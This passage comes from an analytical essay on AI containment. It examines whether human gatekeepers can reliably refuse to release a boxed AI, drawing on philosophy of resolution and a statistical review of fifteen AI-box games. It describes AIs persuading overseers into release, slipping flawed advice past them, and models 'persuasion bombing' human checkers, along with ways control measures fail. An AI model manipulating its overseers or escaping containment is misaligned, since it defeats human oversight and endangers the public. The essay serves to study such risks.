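Böhme accepts a similar limit. His estimate of the remaining risk applies only to an attacker with no more resources and no better tools than the tester, and it excludes any flaw that the tester's tool could never have triggered. For example, if a phone app fails only when the battery is low, a tool that can't simulate a low battery will never reveal the failure. The same limit applies to people who play a more capable AI in test conversations. Gatekeeper tests do have one advantage over software tests, because a release is obvious, whereas a program can fail without the tester noticing.

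The Good–Turing estimate can be too low even without a stronger attacker. *Just Wing It* (2024) examines sequences in which each observation tends to repeat the one before it. Few kinds of observation then appear exactly once, so the estimate is low even when many kinds remain unseen. When the number of possible kinds is very large, this bias persists in long sequences. Test persuaders who kept reusing whatever had just worked would bias the estimate in the same way.

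The Good–Turing estimate can be restricted to one region of the possibilities, such as appeals to a particular motive, and it is accurate if the analyst fixes the region in advance. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* proposes a different estimator for cases where the data determine which region to examine. An adversary who studied the test records to find a gatekeeper's weak area would also be using the data to choose a region. But even a perfect estimate of how often ordinary conversations reach that area wouldn't show that the gatekeeper is safe, because the adversary would steer the conversation there deliberately.

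Adaptation by the testers themselves seems to do less harm. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) evaluated such estimates on six security-critical programs, using an automated testing tool for a combined 8.2 months. The tool used the results of earlier tests to guide later ones, so its tests were not independent. The estimates were still reasonably accurate, and they improved as the tests accumulated. This is encouraging for builders who want to test with adaptive persuaders. However, the estimates were of what the same tool would find if it continued, not what a more capable attacker would find.

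### Defences that cover many tricks at once

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on the Arbital entry that people are unlikely to build AI systems that pursue a goal with a series of penalties to rule out bad solutions. He thought this approach looked "totally doomed" and expected reasonable people to explore other designs. The builders of a boxed AI might likewise never rely on a list of tricks to block. The argument against the single-trick assumption does not apply to a defence that makes a gatekeeper harder to persuade by any means.

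A broad defence can be useful even if it stops no single trick completely. In the fifty-approach example, halving the success rate of every approach, from 2% to 1%, lowers the total risk from 63.6% to 39.5%. Cutting every approach to 0.2% would lower the total to 9.5%. Eliminating one approach completely, while leaving the others at 2%, lowers it by less than one percentage point.

Arbital's entry suggests giving an AI a list of permitted strategies instead of a list of forbidden ones. Builders could similarly tell a gatekeeper to act only on certain messages, such as forecasts in a fixed format, and disregard everything else. The gatekeeper could apply this rule without knowing any tricks. Refusing every request for release would be a broader policy still, provided a person can keep to it.

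A broad defence can still leave gaps. In Arbital's story, the programmers also widened their rules from particular drugs to whole categories of behaviour, and the AI found options just outside those categories. Schneier described art thieves in California who cut through the walls of houses with a chainsaw. Owners who had secured all their doors and windows might have thought they had covered every way in.

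### What secrecy costs

Because of Yudkowsky's secrecy, people cannot dismiss a release by pointing to one trick. They also cannot find out whether his releases used one approach or several, which they would need to know to test the single-trick assumption, or check whether the players followed the rules.

Schneier advised designers to publish their ciphers because, in his experience, unpublished ones are usually very weak. Cryptographers also publish the attacks that break ciphers. The cryptographer with the three envelopes, however, tried to withhold two attacks for much the same reason that Yudkowsky withheld his transcripts. Both wanted people to stop focusing on one known weakness. But the cryptographer's attacks were written down, so another expert could have opened the envelopes and checked them.

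Hal Finney suggested, in a proposal Yudkowsky printed on his page of rules, that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game and offer reasons to keep the AI in its box. Publishing a transcript of that discussion would make the games somewhat easier to judge, because it would show how committed the gatekeeper had been without revealing how the AI player later succeeded. It wouldn't show how the risk is distributed across approaches, but the players could give their private transcripts to independent readers, who would report only how many approaches had worked and how often.

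### A channel small enough to check

Gatekeepers don't have to guess at tricks if the channel is narrow enough. Neither of Yudkowsky's two concepts applies to domains that people can search completely. For example, even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. If programmers forbid an AI to play in the centre, they can check every other square and confirm that none serves almost the same purpose.

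If the AI may give only ten yes-or-no answers, builders can decide beforehand what the gatekeeper will do after every possible set of replies. The gatekeeper then has no decisions to make during the session that the AI could influence through persuasion. The builders would still have to judge the consequences of each set of replies correctly and make sure that nothing else carried information, such as how long the AI took to answer. Yudkowsky gave a similar warning about his tic-tac-toe example. The computer that plays the game is part of a much more complicated world, so a complete list of moves on the board may not cover everything the machine can do.

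## Can a gatekeeper simply decide never to say yes?

A gatekeeper may not need to foresee the AI's arguments. The AI leaves its box only if the gatekeeper agrees, and the gatekeeper can answer "no" to everything, including arguments they can't fault. This is the strongest reply to the worry about persuasion, because a refusal that ignores what the AI says works equally well against tricks nobody has thought of.

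### A rock on the button

A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay made this point by imagining a rock on the refusal button. Similarly, a forum user who was baffled by reports of the AI-box game wrote that he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages.

The rock can't be persuaded because it can't read the AI's messages. A person could also avoid persuasion by ignoring them, but then the builders would learn nothing from the conversation. The game forbids this too, since its rules, as summarized in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, require the gatekeeper to talk to the AI for the full two hours.

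A more useful gatekeeper reads and understands every message but still refuses to release the AI. In a discussion of *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, a player's account of failing to get out, one commenter planned to answer every offer with "That might very well be so, but I won't let you out either way" and expected to be bored for two hours. But if this policy is irrational, a thoughtful gatekeeper has a reason to drop it halfway through. Even if it is rational, it may be too hard to keep.

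### Is it rational to ignore every argument?

In 1972 the philosopher Saul Kripke lectured on a paradox that seems to justify ignoring all evidence against what one knows. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes his argument step by step. Applied to a gatekeeper, it would run:

1. I know that this AI is dangerous.
2. If it is dangerous, any evidence that it is safe is misleading, because it leads to a false conclusion.
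3. So I know that any such evidence is misleading.
4. If I accept the evidence, I will lose a true belief or gain a false one, which I want above all to avoid.
5. So I should resolve now not to let any such evidence influence me.

The same reasoning would let anyone who knows something dismiss any evidence against it, even though each step looks plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives an example from the philosopher Roy Sorensen. I know my car is in the car park. A reliable colleague then reports that he saw a car just like mine being towed away. Since my car is in the car park, I conclude his report is misleading. I can dismiss a call from the towing company, and even the sight of the empty space, in the same way.

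Gilbert Harman, who published the paradox in 1973, answered that new evidence can change what I know. Once Doug has spoken, I no longer know that my car is in the car park, so I no longer know that his report is misleading. Sorensen adds that I still know the conditional "if my car is there, Doug's report is misleading", but I can't apply it because I no longer know that my car is there.

Harman's answer doesn't settle the gatekeeper's case. Kripke replied that he meant a resolution made in advance, while the person still has the knowledge. Salow (2024) points out in *Fallibility and Dogmatism* that Harman explains why we shouldn't ignore evidence once we have it, but not why we shouldn't take a pill beforehand that would stop us changing our minds, or avoid everyone who disagrees with us. A gatekeeper who decides in advance never to say yes is taking the same kind of precaution.

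Salow argues that such precautions are usually unjustified. If one reliable newspaper has told you that Arsenal won, you should expect the next reliable newspaper to agree, so you have no reason to avoid it. In other cases, you think you might meet evidence strong enough to change your mind. Suppose you lift a suitcase and judge that it weighs between 12 and 18 kilograms. If you learned that it weighs more than 17.5, you would no longer be sure that it weighs less than 18. You can't justify avoiding this evidence as a way to protect a true belief, because you can't assume the belief would still be true if the evidence turned up.

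However, Salow assumes that you will respond rationally to the evidence, and he accepts that if you won't, avoiding it needn't be dogmatic. He makes a similar allowance for people who expect some of their evidence to be false. I. J. Good argued in 1967 that gathering free evidence always maximises the expected value of a decision, but Salow notes that this result assumes you are certain that no falsehood will become part of your evidence. A gatekeeper can't be certain of that when the AI may lie, and may not respond rationally to an AI that argues better than they do.

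These reasons for refusing to listen are better than the one Kripke's argument provides, because the gatekeeper rarely knows that the AI is dangerous. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* defends ignoring evidence against something one knows. In its example, an airport guard doesn't need to screen a passenger because he knows the passenger is carrying nothing harmful. Builders put an AI in a box largely because they don't know whether it is harmful.

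A gatekeeper is like an auditor described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The auditor expects someone to give him a biased list of facts, and he ignores the list when it arrives. He can do this without being dogmatic because he has independent evidence that the list is biased.

### Not acting on arguments one can't refute

Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) defends a more general version of this policy. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, begins with a friend who complained that he couldn't hire people with the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought you should accept the conclusion of a valid argument even if you don't like it.

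Alexander thought most people were right to lack this skill. When he was younger, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, until Velikovsky's defenders convinced him again. Other cranks convinced him too, although their theories contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this subject, so he stopped trying and kept his earlier beliefs. He named the policy after "learned helplessness", psychologists' term for giving up after repeated failures to control what happens.

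The policy follows from Bayes's theorem. An argument should change the gatekeeper's mind only to the extent that a safe AI is more likely to produce it than a dangerous one. Suppose the gatekeeper thinks the AI has a 50% chance of being safe. Suppose also that a safe AI would make a convincing case for its release 95% of the time, and a dangerous one 90% of the time. After hearing a convincing case, the gatekeeper should put the probability of safety at 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If dangerous AIs were as convincing as safe ones, the probability should stay at 50%.

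When the AI argues much better than the gatekeeper, the gatekeeper's failure to refute an argument is weak evidence that the argument is sound. The gatekeeper can therefore admit to having no answer and still rationally refuse.

But the policy doesn't justify ignoring claims the gatekeeper can check. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, and even a dangerous AI can't write a valid proof of a false theorem. The gatekeeper should discount how convincing a message feels when they can't check it. They probably can't check whether an AI would behave well after its release, since even a correct proof would depend on assumptions about the AI and the world that someone would have to judge.

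### Does a resolution hold?

People who trust themselves to refuse often say they would decide firmly beforehand. Yudkowsky told his first opponent that he could make any resolution, as strongly and as far in advance as he liked. Some gatekeepers have held out in such games, so resolutions can work. The philosopher Richard Holton has studied how resolutions work and why they fail.

In Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, a resolution is an intention meant to defeat desires that a person expects to have later. Holton defines weakness of will as unreasonably abandoning a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat, whereas philosophers have traditionally defined it as acting against one's own judgement of what is best. On Holton's definition, someone who thinks he should stop eating meat but has never intended to stop is inconsistent but not weak-willed.

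Holton's definition matters because temptation can change a person's judgement. By the time they give in, they may sincerely think giving in is best, though they would have disagreed when calmer. A gatekeeper who releases the AI may likewise feel no conflict. If they resolved only to do what they thought best, they will have kept their resolution.

Holton's remedy is to leave the question closed. He distinguishes reconsidering a resolution, which suspends it, from "rehearsing" it, which means recalling it, and perhaps the reasons for it, while leaving it in force. He compares suspending a resolution to removing the bolts from a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. Once they are out, nobody can hold the water back. Rehearsing is like inspecting the bolts without removing them, but he admits that it often turns into reconsideration.

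He cites experiments in which the psychologist Walter Mischel offered children one cookie at any time, or two if they waited for an adult to return. Children who could see either reward did much worse than those who could not. Many of those who managed to wait covered their eyes, sang or invented games, and one took a nap. The forum user who would read other web pages had hit on the same method. It suits a child waiting for a cookie better than a gatekeeper, whose job is to read what the AI writes. (Holton also relied on experiments suggesting that willpower tires like a muscle, but psychologists have since disputed them.)

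Critics doubt that a decision not to reconsider can itself withstand temptation. In a later book, Holton described a resolution as two intentions, one to do something and another not to let that intention be deflected. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, argues that a temptation strong enough to overcome one of these will overcome both. Her argument relies on the principle that if you seem to have a reason for some end, you seem to have an equally strong reason for the only sensible means to it. If smoking now seems right, and you can't sensibly smoke without first dropping your resolution, then dropping it seems right too.

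Liberman would replace the intention not to reconsider with a desire not to. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) objects that this fails too, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so prominent that extra reasons for holding out won't be enough. These objections may be too strong, since people do sometimes keep difficult resolutions. But they apply with more force to a gatekeeper than to someone who has given up smoking, because an AI can dispute the gatekeeper's reasons for refusing and for having made a rule about it.

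Even a strong will may not stop a gatekeeper from releasing a dangerous AI. Holton says that someone who revises a resolution because they have become convinced that it rested on a false premise doesn't show weakness of will. This holds even if the new belief is unreasonable, provided that temptation didn't produce it. A gatekeeper who resolved to refuse because the AI might be dangerous, and now believes that it is safe, fits this description. Only a resolution to refuse even a safe AI would avoid the problem, and Holton would call it stubborn to keep such a resolution without good reason.

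### Binding oneself in advance

The social theorist Jon Elster studied a different solution in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Homer's Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he told them to tie him tighter if he begged them to let him go.

Elster says people bind themselves when they carry out one decision now to make it more likely that they will carry out another later. He required the earlier decision to set off some causal process in the outside world, so a private resolution doesn't count as binding, however firm it is. Ulysses was tied to the mast, so the ship would sail past the Sirens even if he lost his judgement and willpower and wanted to steer towards them.

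The ropes protected Ulysses only because his crew couldn't hear the Sirens. If the crew had listened to the song, he would have depended on their willpower instead of his own, and if they had then obeyed his orders, the Sirens could have steered the ship through him. A gatekeeper who hands the release switch to a colleague has the same two problems, so the colleague must not talk with the AI and must not release it just because the gatekeeper now asks.

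### What it costs never to open the gate

A gatekeeper who always refuses exercises no judgement, so a safe AI stays locked up along with a dangerous one. Builders who want that result could leave out the release switch and do without a gatekeeper. Yampolskiy, who according to Chalmers would never release a boxed AI, might accept permanent confinement. Builders who hope to release a safe AI eventually would lose whatever benefit they expected from releasing it.

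Sometimes, though, a gatekeeper loses nothing by always refusing. Suppose that releasing a dangerous AI would be a thousand times as bad as releasing a safe one would be good. Release is then worthwhile, on average, only if the odds that the AI is safe exceed 1,000 to 1. Suppose also that the most convincing case the gatekeeper could hear is 100 times as likely to come from a safe AI as from a dangerous one, which is a generous assumption. If the odds of safety start at 1 to 1, that case raises them only to 100 to 1, so even a gatekeeper who judged perfectly would refuse every time.

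If other evidence had already put the probability of safety at 95%, the odds of safety would start at 19 to 1 and rise to 1,900 to 1. A blanket refusal would then prevent a worthwhile release. The value of the gatekeeper's judgement therefore depends heavily on evidence from outside the conversation, such as inspections of the AI's internal workings or tests whose results it can't control. The builders can weigh that evidence without the gatekeeper, so a rule against releasing the AI on the basis of anything it says gives up much less benefit than a rule against ever releasing it.

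### Harm without a release

A gatekeeper who always refuses controls only whether the AI is released. The AI still affects the outside world each time the builders use one of its answers. Vinge's prisoner used helpful advice to get free, but an AI could also do harm by giving bad advice while still in its box. If it designs a drug with a hidden flaw and a company makes the drug, patients will suffer.

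Readers of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay disagreed about a similar case, in which a gatekeeper uses a medical discovery the AI has offered. One thought the gatekeeper had in effect already let the AI out. Another pointed out that the game's rules don't count this as a release. Both were right, and the game is limited as a test of containment because a gatekeeper can win it while giving the AI a good deal of influence.

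Firms already rely on people to check what language models produce. The business school MIT Sloan describes a conversation between pharmaceutical executives and Steven Randazzo, a visiting researcher at Harvard University who has studied how models respond to such checks. The executives asked what the big deal was, since they had "humans in the loop". Randazzo replied that this safeguard is vulnerable to what he and his coauthors call "persuasion bombing", in which a model defends its answer with escalating rhetoric until the person accepts it. The people doing these checks were in a position similar to that of a gatekeeper deciding whether to use an AI's advice, though they were not guarding a box and, as far as the account shows, had not resolved to refuse.

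A gatekeeper can refuse every request for release and still pass on the AI's useful answers, but one who also rejects all its advice makes the AI useless. The gatekeeper therefore has to accept some advice, and deciding which to accept takes the judgement that a blanket refusal was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Refusals that can survive the conversation

A commenter on the frustrated player's post suggested that a real gatekeeper could answer a plausible argument by thinking about it overnight and asking other smart people, which the game doesn't allow. This would give the gatekeeper time to recover if their judgement had shifted only temporarily. It wouldn't help much if the AI had given them a false belief they couldn't check, since they would probably still hold it in the morning and might pass it on to the people they consulted.

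A refusal is more dependable if the gatekeeper has no power to reverse it. Builders could give the gatekeeper a terminal with no release function, so that a persuaded gatekeeper could only ask for the AI's release. They could leave the decision to people who never read the AI's messages, and settle in advance which test results would justify a release. Those people would also need to disregard the gatekeeper's opinion, or the AI could influence them through the gatekeeper. The tests would have to be ones a dangerous AI couldn't pass by pretending to be safe, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

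Builders can treat advice in much the same way. A laboratory could test the AI's drug design as it would test any unknown compound, without seeing the AI's argument for it. This works for answers that people can check independently. For a long-range forecast or a political strategy, the AI's own reasoning may be most of the evidence, and whoever decides whether to act on it has to read and judge that reasoning.

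## The AI-box games: rules, results and what they show

People have tried to test whether a gatekeeper's resolve holds by playing the AI-box game. Players have published first-hand results for at least fifteen games since 2002, and the gatekeeper released the AI in seven of them.

Gatekeepers lost some of the games. It is harder to say what else the games show, because the players volunteered, mostly kept their transcripts secret, and knew there was nothing dangerous in the box.

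### The rules

The two games that Yudkowsky played before he wrote his rules had only two agreed conditions, secrecy and a minimum of two hours. He says he kept to the AI player's rules in both games anyway, and wishes he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules earlier. The main rules are:

- The players talk in a private text channel for a minimum time that they agree beforehand. Yudkowsky recommends that the AI player ask for at least two hours.
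- There is one gatekeeper, who can't consult friends or a committee and must keep talking to the AI until the minimum time is up.
- The AI player can't bribe or threaten the gatekeeper outside the fiction. The only real money is a sum that the AI player pays if the gatekeeper holds out.
- The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily decides to release it.
- The AI player dictates the results of any test that the gatekeeper runs on the AI.
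- If the players disagree about a rule, the gatekeeper decides.

The rule about tests gives the AI player a lot of control over the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply "here it is", and within the game the cure works. If the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the AI player says what the gatekeeper sees. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. Without a rule like this, a gatekeeper could win by asking for things that no human player can produce.

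But the story doesn't oblige the gatekeeper to care. Yudkowsky lets gatekeepers resist with logic, illogic or flat refusal, and they can step out of character. They may reply, for example, "I don't care how you were built, I'm not letting you out." He admits that the contest may be one-sided, but says its purpose is to settle a disputed question, so finding that one player has no chance of winning would be a legitimate answer.

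The gatekeeper has to listen for at least two hours, and the AI player may continue for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to stay. The second game in 2002 lasted around four hours, by Yudkowsky's estimate, and so did the game described in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Both gatekeepers could have stopped after two hours and won. If every game had ended after two hours, the AI would have won at most five of the fifteen instead of seven, so any release rate has to be reported with the length of the conversations.

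Players also disagree about what "keep talking" means. Tuxedage complained in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that a gatekeeper could type "k" after every message without reading any, or browse other websites during the game. He thought this violated the spirit of the game and banned it in his own version. Others read Yudkowsky's rules as banning it already. The fifteen games therefore didn't all test the same thing, and some gatekeepers had an easier job.

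### The results

Yudkowsky played the AI in both 2002 games. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean was the gatekeeper in July, with $20 at stake. Both let the AI out. Yudkowsky later said that McFadzean knew what had happened to Russell and had said it didn't prove anything.

In his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky reported three more games. People had started offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out, and he accepted after checking that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped playing because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

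Tuxedage, a member of the same forum, lost his first game as the AI in January 2013. He then won one game as the gatekeeper, against Fjoelsvider, and one as the AI, against SoundLogic. He lost his next two games and won the two after that. At the end of 2013 he gave his record as three wins and three losses. The games he announced add up to four wins and three losses, so he evidently counted only his games as the AI.

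The gatekeeper in the 2024 game was a software engineer who had at first dismissed the invitation, believing it was impossible to lose. Ra, who played the AI, lived with the gatekeeper, and they played from separate rooms with no money at stake. By the end the gatekeeper was exhausted and had released the AI. The gatekeeper wrote, "Part of me couldn't believe I had actually given in", and still partly felt that way when the post was published.

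Two other AI players published reports of losing. One was the frustrated player whose gatekeeper kept referring requests to imaginary authorities. The other gave up before the time ran out.

| Who played the AI | Games | AI released | AI kept in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2002, for $10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky, July 2002, for $20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky, later games for thousands of dollars | 3 | 1 | 2 |
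| Tuxedage, 2013 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Fjoelsvider, with Tuxedage as gatekeeper | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ra, 2024, for no money | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The frustrated player | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The player who gave up | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 7 | 8 |

A commenter under Tuxedage's post recalled a series of games by one player, probably Justin Corwin's, in which every gatekeeper but one released the AI. The exception was a fundamentalist Christian woman who considered artificial intelligence immoral and refused to discuss the matter beyond a certain point. The commenter gave no number of games, described their own memory as "extremely fallible", and allowed that the player might have made it all up, so the totals exclude this series.

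Some gatekeepers have also mentioned wins without describing the games. One commenter on the 2024 post played a friend in about 2015 and won "with ease". Another, who had also won, wondered whether people fail to report victories that seemed predictable, and nobody knows how many games have gone unreported.

### What the numbers can bear

Yudkowsky got out in three of his five games, or 60%. To see how little five games can tell us, suppose he has the same chance p of getting out of every game, and that one game doesn't affect the next. The probability that he wins at least three of five is:

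10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p, his chance of winning a game, were 14.7%, he would win three or more only 2.5% of the time, so a lower value would make his record surprisingly good. If p were 94.7%, he would win three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, so a higher value would make it surprisingly poor. The values in between form the 95% confidence interval, about 15% to 95%. His record is therefore consistent with a failure rate anywhere from about six times in seven to about one time in twenty.

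Adding Tuxedage's six games as the AI narrows the interval a little. Together, the two men got out in six of eleven games, which gives an interval of about 23% to 83%. But this treats two players with different skills and rules as one persuader, so the narrower interval isn't a better estimate.

The interval also accounts only for chance. It assumes that the known games are a fair sample of all games, which they probably aren't. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, a forum post sceptical of the results, puts the AI's success rate at about half, which matches the seven releases in fifteen. But suppose that AI players win only 5% of games, and that people report every release but only one in twenty gatekeeper wins. Out of 1,000 games, the public would hear of 50 releases and about 48 gatekeeper wins, so the AI would seem to win about half the time.

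Experience hadn't given Tuxedage a stable estimate of how hard it is to get out, either. He thought a release was "definitely the exception rather than the norm". As far as he knew at the time, only he and Yudkowsky had ever won as the AI, out of a great many games, and he advised gatekeepers that they should win by default. Yet in the same post he called getting out "ridiculously easy" compared with what most people assume. Soon afterwards he lost his next two games.

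Unreported games are less of a problem for Yudkowsky's own five, because he reported his losses as well as his wins. His record is therefore good evidence against the claim that gatekeepers like his would release him no more than 1% of the time. If that were true, the chance of three or more releases in five games would be about one in 100,000. Players could solve the problem for future games by publicly announcing each game and its stake beforehand, as he suggested, so that people notice when a result is missing. The players in the 2024 game told only a few friends.

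The gatekeepers weren't a representative sample of people either. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against confident supporters of boxing, which suits a demonstration aimed at them. The *Lord of the Rings* post objects that most gatekeepers in these games think a great deal about strange AI scenarios and are unusually willing to let an argument change their minds. It recommends people with simple moral convictions who don't reflect on them much, or people trained not to give way, such as prison guards. The woman in the half-remembered series would fit this advice, but she is one person in an unreliable story, and the rules might not allow a gatekeeper to refuse to discuss the matter.

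AI players are scarcer than gatekeepers and probably even less typical. When Yudkowsky invited forum members to arrange their own games, he said that plenty of people wanted to play the gatekeeper, but it was much harder to find someone to play the AI, let alone someone who expected to win. Tuxedage raised his price to $300 a game, plus $450 if he won. One reader of the 2024 post offered to play gatekeeper at ten-to-one odds, staking at least $10,000 against $1,000, so an AI player would break even with a one-in-eleven chance of winning. The reader predicted that nobody would accept, but people might turn down even a favorable bet because they couldn't afford to lose $1,000 or didn't want to spend two hours trying to wear down a stranger.

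### Money and real danger

A common objection is that the gatekeepers had no reason to care. They knew they weren't releasing a dangerous AI, and some stood to lose only ten or twenty dollars. The programmer Hal Finney, who was impressed by the first results, wrote to Yudkowsky in July 2002 to ask what consequences the gatekeepers had imagined for changing their minds, and why they had wanted to keep the AI in the box at all.

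Yudkowsky's record seems to support the objection. He won both games with small stakes but only one of the three with large stakes. The gatekeeper who released him in the large-stakes game he won later wrote that he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see the methods. He didn't think Yudkowsky could win against anyone with a real reason outside the game to hold out.

Five games are too few to establish this. If the stakes made no difference, and Yudkowsky's three wins had fallen at random among his five games, he would still have won both small-stake games 30% of the time. The two sets of games also differed in other ways. Gatekeepers in the early games received money for holding out, while those in the later games had to pay for giving in. The later gatekeepers also seemed to Yudkowsky to be curious rather than sincerely convinced that a transhuman AI would fail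 to persuade them. If money explains the difference, gatekeepers who were less sure of themselves held out better because they had more to lose, which would be a hopeful sign for real containment. But there were too few games to choose between these explanations.

Several critics suggest that gatekeepers who worry about AI would lose on purpose so that others take the danger more seriously. Nobody guarding a real AI would have this motive, so a release that depended on it would not be evidence about containment. No published result rules out this motive, although the gatekeeper in the 2024 game insists that they played to win once the game had started.

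Defenders of the games answer that the gatekeeper also has an easier job than a real one. The 2024 gatekeeper had to hold out for a few hours, and pointed out that a real one might work an eight-hour shift every day. The person playing the AI was clever and charismatic, but not extraordinarily so, and could escape only by persuasion. The gatekeeper admitted that the low stakes and the easy conditions don't necessarily cancel out, but thought that a win by a player with these limits was at least weak evidence that a superintelligence could persuade a gatekeeper too.

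Real stakes would also make a gatekeeper more afraid of releasing the AI, but might give them more to gain, because a real AI could produce a cure for cancer. In the game, the cure exists only because a player said so. We don't know whether fear or hope would be stronger, and it would probably depend on the gatekeeper.

### A story told by one side

Another weakness of the game is that the AI player controls the story. If a real gatekeeper asked for proof that the AI was harmless, the answer would depend on the AI, the test and the people running it, but in the game the AI player can say that the test came out well. One commenter on the *Lord of the Rings* post noted that a real gatekeeper might be arrested for releasing an AI, a risk that the AI player can remove from the story.

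Gatekeepers who understand the rules know that the AI player has invented every favourable test, and that they may ignore those tests. A gatekeeper who gives in anyway may have accepted the story the way readers accept the premises of a novel. The outcome alone doesn't show whether this happened or the gatekeeper was convinced by evidence.

The imaginary week for reflection shows the same problem. When a week passes for the character, the player gets no time to think and is just as tired as before.

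Anders Sandberg suggested to Yudkowsky in 2002 that players could run the game as a role-playing scenario, with a setting that gave the gatekeeper stronger reasons to keep the AI in. This might answer Finney's question, since everyone would know what the gatekeeper was supposed to be protecting. Sandberg thought of trying it with his own gaming group but worried that it might be too easy, because in their last session they had accepted a proposal from a posthuman with a bad reputation. Even with a stronger setting, people who enjoy role-playing may do whatever makes a good story.

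The story can also lead to a gatekeeper win that few people would call successful containment. The frustrated player's gatekeeper never released the AI, so the game counts as a refusal. But by the end, the AI had access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones, and the gatekeeper had allowed the release of nanobots that the AI had designed.

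### What outsiders can check

Players rarely publish their transcripts, so outsiders have to trust the reported result. One critic of the 2024 post pointed out that the gatekeepers in all the reported releases might have agreed to pretend they were persuaded. The AI player could have paid them, or they could have decided that the public warning was worth the embarrassment.

In 2002, when someone raised the possibility of cheating, Yudkowsky replied that the AI player can't fake a release alone because the gatekeeper has to announce it. He added that if the AI player can get the gatekeeper to go along with breaking the rules, "that shows something in itself". But that shows much less than the game is meant to show, because plenty of people who would agree to exaggerate the result of a game would never release a dangerous machine.

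An outsider has checked at least one game, Tuxedage's win against SoundLogic. A forum member read the log and confirmed that the game followed the rules. The critic of the 2024 post proposed making such checks standard. With both players' permission, a trusted reader would report only whether the AI player had bribed the gatekeeper and whether the gatekeeper had given in to spread the word about AI safety. This would keep the conversation private and could rule out the two most damaging explanations for an AI win. But the reader would still have to judge motives from the log, and a gatekeeper who wanted to lose might not say so.

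It is hard to believe, however, that fraud explains all the releases. Seven games ended in a release, with three different people playing the AI. If each of the seven reports had an independent 30% chance of being false, the chance that all were false would be about 0.02%. The reports aren't fully independent, because the players belonged to overlapping communities with similar worries about AI, so the true chance must be higher. But it would be large only if a willingness to lie were widely shared.

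### Is one release enough?

Defenders of the games usually argue that one win by the AI player is enough. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that the game was meant to show that people were wrong when they said they couldn't imagine anything that would convince them against their will. The gatekeeper in the 2024 game also thought one win was enough, because the rules make the AI player's task so hard.

One genuine release refutes the general claim that a person who has firmly decided to refuse can never be talked out of it in a text conversation. It doesn't matter how the players were chosen or how many other games ended in refusal. Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but that is enough to refute this claim if even one of the anecdotes is reliable.

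As McFadzean himself said, Russell's decision to release the AI didn't prove that McFadzean would do the same, and McFadzean's later decision to release it doesn't prove that anyone else would. Strictly speaking, the games show only that the seven people who gave in could be persuaded. Still, several of them had been as confident as the people who now offer to bet that they would refuse. Hearing about them should make a confident person less sure, unless that person can point to a relevant difference between themselves and those who gave in.

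Even for those seven people, the games establish the claim only under game conditions. Defenders extend it to real boxes by arguing that a human player is weaker than the AI people imagine. A capable enough AI could send any message a human player could, so if a human can find words that work, the AI can too. But the argument holds only if the same words would work on the same person when the danger is real, and the games can't show that. A real AI would be a stronger persuader facing a more cautious gatekeeper, and nobody has measured how much either difference matters.

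A release in the game makes the existence claim more plausible for a real gatekeeper but doesn't prove it. It is stronger evidence than the argument from imagination, because one person had to find actual words and another had to respond to them. It should most change the minds of people who had thought such a release almost impossible. The 2024 gatekeeper already believed that a superintelligence would get out, and wrote that winning the game wouldn't have shown much about holding out against one. This gatekeeper was surprised, however, to lose to another human.

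### What the games say about reliability

Containment needs a gatekeeper who refuses repeatedly, and the existence-proof defence doesn't show how often gatekeepers refuse. The sampling problems matter a great deal for estimating that rate. If we took Yudkowsky's record at face value, even the bottom of the interval, a 15% chance of release in each conversation, would rule out relying on such gatekeepers, because ten independent conversations would include at least one release about 80% of the time. But his gatekeepers were volunteers in a game with no real AI, so the figure can't be applied to trained people guarding one.

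The refusals are no more useful to supporters of the box. Eight of the fifteen gatekeepers held out, which shows that people can refuse a determined human player for two hours. To show with 95% confidence that a given kind of gatekeeper gives in less than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 refusals in a row. They would also need to report every game and choose the gatekeepers as they would choose real ones. The published games fall far short of this and include seven releases.

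Soon after SoundLogic lost, he was asked whether he still endorsed his decision to release the AI. He wasn't sure at first, but after a fair bit of thought he said that he didn't. He described a "phase" in which he had wanted to let the AI out, which had lasted too long for him to call it a spur-of-the-moment lapse. If that is typical, asking gatekeepers about their views before and after a conversation would miss the danger, because they might sincerely favour refusal both times and still release the AI in between.

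In all fifteen games, the persuader was a human who typed at human speed and, in most cases, had played only once or a few times. The games cannot show whether a machine would be more persuasive than these players.

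## Experiments on how persuasive AI systems are

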